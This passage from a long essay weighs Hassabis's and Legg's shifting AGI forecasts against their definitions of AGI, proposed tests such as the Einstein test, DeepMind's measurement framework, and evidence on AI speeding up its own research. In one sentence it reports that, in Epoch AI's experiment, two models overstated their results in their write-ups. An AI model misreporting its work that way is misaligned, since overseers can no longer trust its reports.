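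The October forecast has a similar problem. According to 澎湃新闻, it was based partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that Hassabis also runs. Isomorphic had raised $2.1 billion in May, and in February it had announced a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins in the hardest cases. This is impressive, but a system specialised in molecules is poor evidence about when general AI will arrive, and Isomorphic is not a neutral judge of its own system.

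Memory is a less obvious problem than money. The first "on track" statement in the table dates from February 2024, when ChatGPT had been out for more than a year and many people expected AGI soon. Anyone who had held several loose expectations in 2010 would by then most easily remember the one that was coming true.

However, the 2015 WIRED UK profile shows that Hassabis didn't invent the twenty-year timeline after the fact. His dates were also often later than those of his rivals. In January 2025, by Kanchwala's account, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI would overtake nearly everyone at nearly every task within two to three years. That same month, according to Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025), Hassabis criticised people who hype AI for business reasons and said he didn't expect any laboratory to reach AGI that year. The Asia Business Daily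 pointed out in *Hussabis, Google DeepMind CEO, "Human-level AI to emerge within 5-10 years* that his March estimate of five to ten years was also later than the predictions of Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He could have matched his rivals' dates if he had only wanted to raise money and excitement.

This counts in his favour, but by less than it seems to, because caution also suited DeepMind. Google was behind on chatbots in 2023 and much of 2024, and if AGI was still several years off, it had more time to catch up. The idea that AGI might need another breakthrough also flattered DeepMind. Hassabis told Fridman that he quite liked it when the terrain got harder, because DeepMind was better placed than its rivals to invent something new. He estimated that Google's laboratories had produced 80 to 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI.

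By October 2026 Hassabis was using the same words Amodei had, "two to three years", though 21 months later and with a different definition of the goal. His record of giving later dates than his rivals is therefore a reason to trust his 2025 forecasts more than his latest one.

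## What would count as AGI, and where things stand in December 2026

Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is only as precise as his definition of AGI. He defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and he told an audience at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore in February 2026 that this definition "has never changed". He uses humans as the standard because the brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible, as he explains in IISc's *Fireside Chat*.

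A month earlier, at Davos, Hassabis had told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that he meant "all" literally. The system would need the creativity to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art. It would also need physical intelligence, the control that elite athletes have over their bodies, and he said robotics was still a long way from that. Kantrowitz suggested that people would call such a system superintelligent. Hassabis replied "Of course not", because individual humans have done these things. He said a superintelligence could do what no human brain can, such as think in 14 dimensions.

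Kantrowitz has a point, though. Individual people have had each of these abilities, but nobody has had all of them. A system that matched the best person in every field would be far more capable than anyone who has lived, so this target is much harder to reach than "human-level AI" suggests.

### The Einstein test

As a test, Hassabis proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. (The Bangalore transcript has "1950", clearly a slip.) Kanchwala reported the same terms in October. *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, attributes another version to him, in which the cutoff is 1901 and the goal is special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time.

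The choice of cutoff year matters a lot. A system with a 1901 cutoff would have to work out for itself that time is not absolute. If the cutoff were 1911, it would already have special relativity and Einstein's 1907 insight that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. It would still have to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the right equations, which took Einstein until November 1915. But that task is more mathematical, and mathematics is one of the things AI does best.

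The test is also hard to run. Today's models have all been trained on texts about relativity, so researchers would have to train a new one only on old texts. Some have begun testing such models on historic discoveries, according to Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens*. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models are trained on, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little training data. A success could also be misleading, because a physicist who asks the model to reconcile gravity with special relativity has already identified the problem for it.

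One of DeepMind's own researchers, Zahavy (2026), argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump to a new hypothesis that would explain what one sees. This is abduction, which he distinguishes from deduction (applying a rule to a case) and induction (inferring a rule from many cases). He grants that a model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions. But Einstein couldn't have found those assumptions by induction, because he had too few observations, or by deduction, because nobody can deduce their own premises. Zahavy suggests giving language models world models, which simulate how physical things behave.

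This explains why the task is hard, but it is weaker evidence that language models can't do it. A model trained on centuries of science is also trained on accounts of how people arrived at earlier theories, and it might learn to make such jumps from those examples. The essay on 虎嗅网 raises the more practical doubt that a model might generate many strange hypotheses without being able to tell which one deserves years of work.

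Epoch AI ran what amounts to a small Einstein test in October 2026. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, it asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Even 15% is a poor result, because the human method was a much smaller advance than general relativity. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent one.

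An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, followed a month later. Hassabis had argued at Davos that such results would not be enough, because proving a conjecture is much easier than coming up with a breakthrough one. He said current systems were "nowhere near" true invention, however many of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős they solved. That claim is now hard to defend, at least in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is a far bigger problem than those, and mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 160 years, which suggests that the proof needed new ideas as well as long chains of deduction.

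### Legg's two thresholds

Legg splits the goal into minimal and full AGI, so a system can reach the first level without matching Einstein. His test for minimal AGI begins with a suite of all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. If the system passes, teams spend months looking for a weak point, with access to every detail of the system. If they can't find one, the system is minimal AGI, The Decoder reported. Full AGI must also manage exceptional feats such as developing a scientific theory or composing a symphony. That is close to Hassabis's definition, which also includes what athletes can do.

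The search for weak points is a good idea because developers can't prepare for it as they can for a fixed benchmark. But the testers would need to agree on what counts as a weakness, because a team given months could find one in any person. People fall for optical illusions and make arithmetic mistakes, for example.

Comparing the system with real people would help, and Google DeepMind has published a framework for doing so, co-authored by Legg. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

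Under the protocol, testers give the system a broad set of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party audits the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. The testers calculate the percentage of these adults the system beats on each faculty.

A system that beat the median person on all ten faculties would come close to Legg's minimal AGI. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet that standard. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, but even with bell-curve scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only one in eleven would meet it. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny, since no practical sample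 covers the full range of human ability.

The framework can't yet show how close AI is to AGI. Burnell and colleagues illustrated it with hypothetical systems and found large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also didn't list creativity as a separate faculty, because they thought it might be difficult to measure objectively. A system could therefore come top on all ten scales and still fail the Einstein test.

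### Early on one definition, late on another

In December 2025, Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and said he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. The table lists his dates beside Hassabis's, with the end of 2030 as the deadline for the twenty-year plan.

| Goal | Forecast | Years it implies | Compared with the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg, December 2025) | 50% chance by 2028 | 2028 | About two years early |
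| Full AGI (Legg, December 2025) | Three to six years after minimal AGI | 2031 to 2034 | Up to four years late |
| All human abilities, including physical ones (Hassabis, January 2026) | Five to ten years | Early 2031 to early 2036 | Up to five years late |
| The full range of human cognitive abilities (Hassabis, October 2026) | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | One to two years early |

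On Legg's numbers, full AGI by 2030 is even less likely than the table suggests, since 2028 is only his even-odds date for minimal AGI. Suppose that the yearly chance of minimal AGI is constant from the start of 2026 and adds up to 50% by the end of 2028. Suppose also that the wait for full AGI is equally likely to be any length from three to six years. Full AGI can then arrive by the end of 2030 only if minimal AGI comes within u years, where u is five minus the wait. The chance is

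(1/3) ∫₀² (1 − e^(−0.231u)) du ≈ 13%

and the median date for full AGI is about the middle of 2033.

Legg repeated his 50% figure in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of his Financial Times interview. If the chance of AGI arriving were the same each year, the months that had passed without it should have lowered his estimate to about 41%. Either recent progress had made him more optimistic or he was giving a round number.

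Hassabis's estimate changed much more, with the middle of his range moving from mid-2033 to spring 2029 in nine months. He probably did become more optimistic, but he may also have had a less demanding goal in mind by October. Kanchwala's account of the October definition covers cognitive abilities and doesn't mention athletes.

There is also good reason to doubt Legg's estimate of three to six years. His scale assumes that AI will master typical tasks before exceptional ones, but AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis while still failing at some things most people find easy. If AI masters those easy things last, it will already have many of the exceptional abilities when it reaches minimal AGI, and full AGI could follow quickly.

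### The gaps Hassabis named in 2026

Hassabis said "I don't think we are there yet" when asked at a summit in New Delhi in February whether AI matched human intelligence, according to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*. He named four gaps besides creativity in his interviews that winter.

The lack of continual learning is probably the most serious gap, because Hassabis considers learning "synonymous with intelligence". A language model stops learning when its training ends. It can look things up and hold them in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, but the model itself doesn't change. Hassabis said at Davos that nobody had solved this problem. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned from its own games, but he didn't know whether such methods would work in the messier real world. He described Personal Intelligence, a feature Google had released the week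 before to tailor its assistant to each user, as "baby steps".

He also wanted better memory, and thought a model should store only the important things, as the brain does. In June he still said that longer context windows would not be enough and that AI agents also needed to consolidate memories and avoid forgetting, according to 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026). Agents can now keep notes in files and reread them later, which works well enough for a lot of office work but is closer to recording information than to learning a skill.

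Long-term planning has changed the most. In February Mathrubhumi quoted Hassabis saying that AI systems could plan over the short term but not really over the longer term. Coding agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But programmers can test software as they go, whereas Hassabis's example of a long plan was spending four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years. He thinks plans like that need a world model. DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates worlds that users can explore, stayed coherent for only a minute in February, and he talked of extending that over the next four to five years. He called this essential to AGI, so the schedule is slow if AGI is to arrive by 2029.

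The last gap is consistency. Hassabis complained that systems could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then get simple problems wrong when they were worded a certain way. Legg's testers would look for this kind of failure, so it could delay minimal AGI longer than the inability to match an Einstein would. As of September, DeepMind's leaders still acknowledged that AI failed at some basic tasks.

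Legg expects all the gaps in current models to close within one to three years, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (July 2026). That would be between mid-2027 and mid-2029, in line with his forecast for minimal AGI.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people in the industry think AGI has arrived. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, its president, Greg Brockman, said that the AGI era had begun. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived and cited Astra's abilities as evidence. Legg told the Financial Times that these claims were premature. According to 凤凰网, he doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own standard, which is the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

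Legg is clearly right by his own definition, since a system that fails at basic tasks is not minimal AGI. The answer is less clear by OpenAI's standard, because a system could do most valuable work and still have odd weaknesses. Commercial interests also affect how strictly each company defines AGI. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, and Brockman had a new product to promote. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain", but a strict definition suits Google DeepMind when a rival claims to have reached AGI first.

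The company says AGI is close. On 16 September 2026 it launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on what AGI will mean for society. Hassabis and Legg direct it with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. In their launch essay, they use Hassabis's definition of AGI and write of current systems' remaining failures that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The institute's front page introduces the essay with the words "As we near AGI".

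The institute's essays do not represent Google's official view, and its directors expect contributors to disagree and to change their minds (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). One of the later essays, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), treats AGI as a point on a continuum of general intelligence. If this is right, when AGI arrives depends partly on where people choose to put that point.

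### Could AI speed up its own development?

Whether the remaining gaps close by 2030 may depend on how much AI helps to close them. In May, Hassabis told Axios that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement", but that systems were not yet getting better on their own.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

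Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since Hassabis stepped down in August, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His claim and the October findings could both be true if each new advance is harder than the last and AI's help only keeps the pace steady. But the October findings deserve more weight because they rest on measurements and run counter to the company's own excitement about its products.

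The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published in November, puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. That would complete the twenty-year plan about three years early by almost any definition of AGI. On Legg's December 2025 numbers, full AGI that soon was practically impossible. The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That is a narrow basis for such a large claim, given that Google DeepMind has found no such effect at its own laboratory.

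In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They expect AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The Riemann proof and Epoch AI's experiment fit this pattern well. If the gap lasts, the Einstein test is further off than the proof suggests, and so is minimal AGI, because many things that most people can do have no checkable answer.
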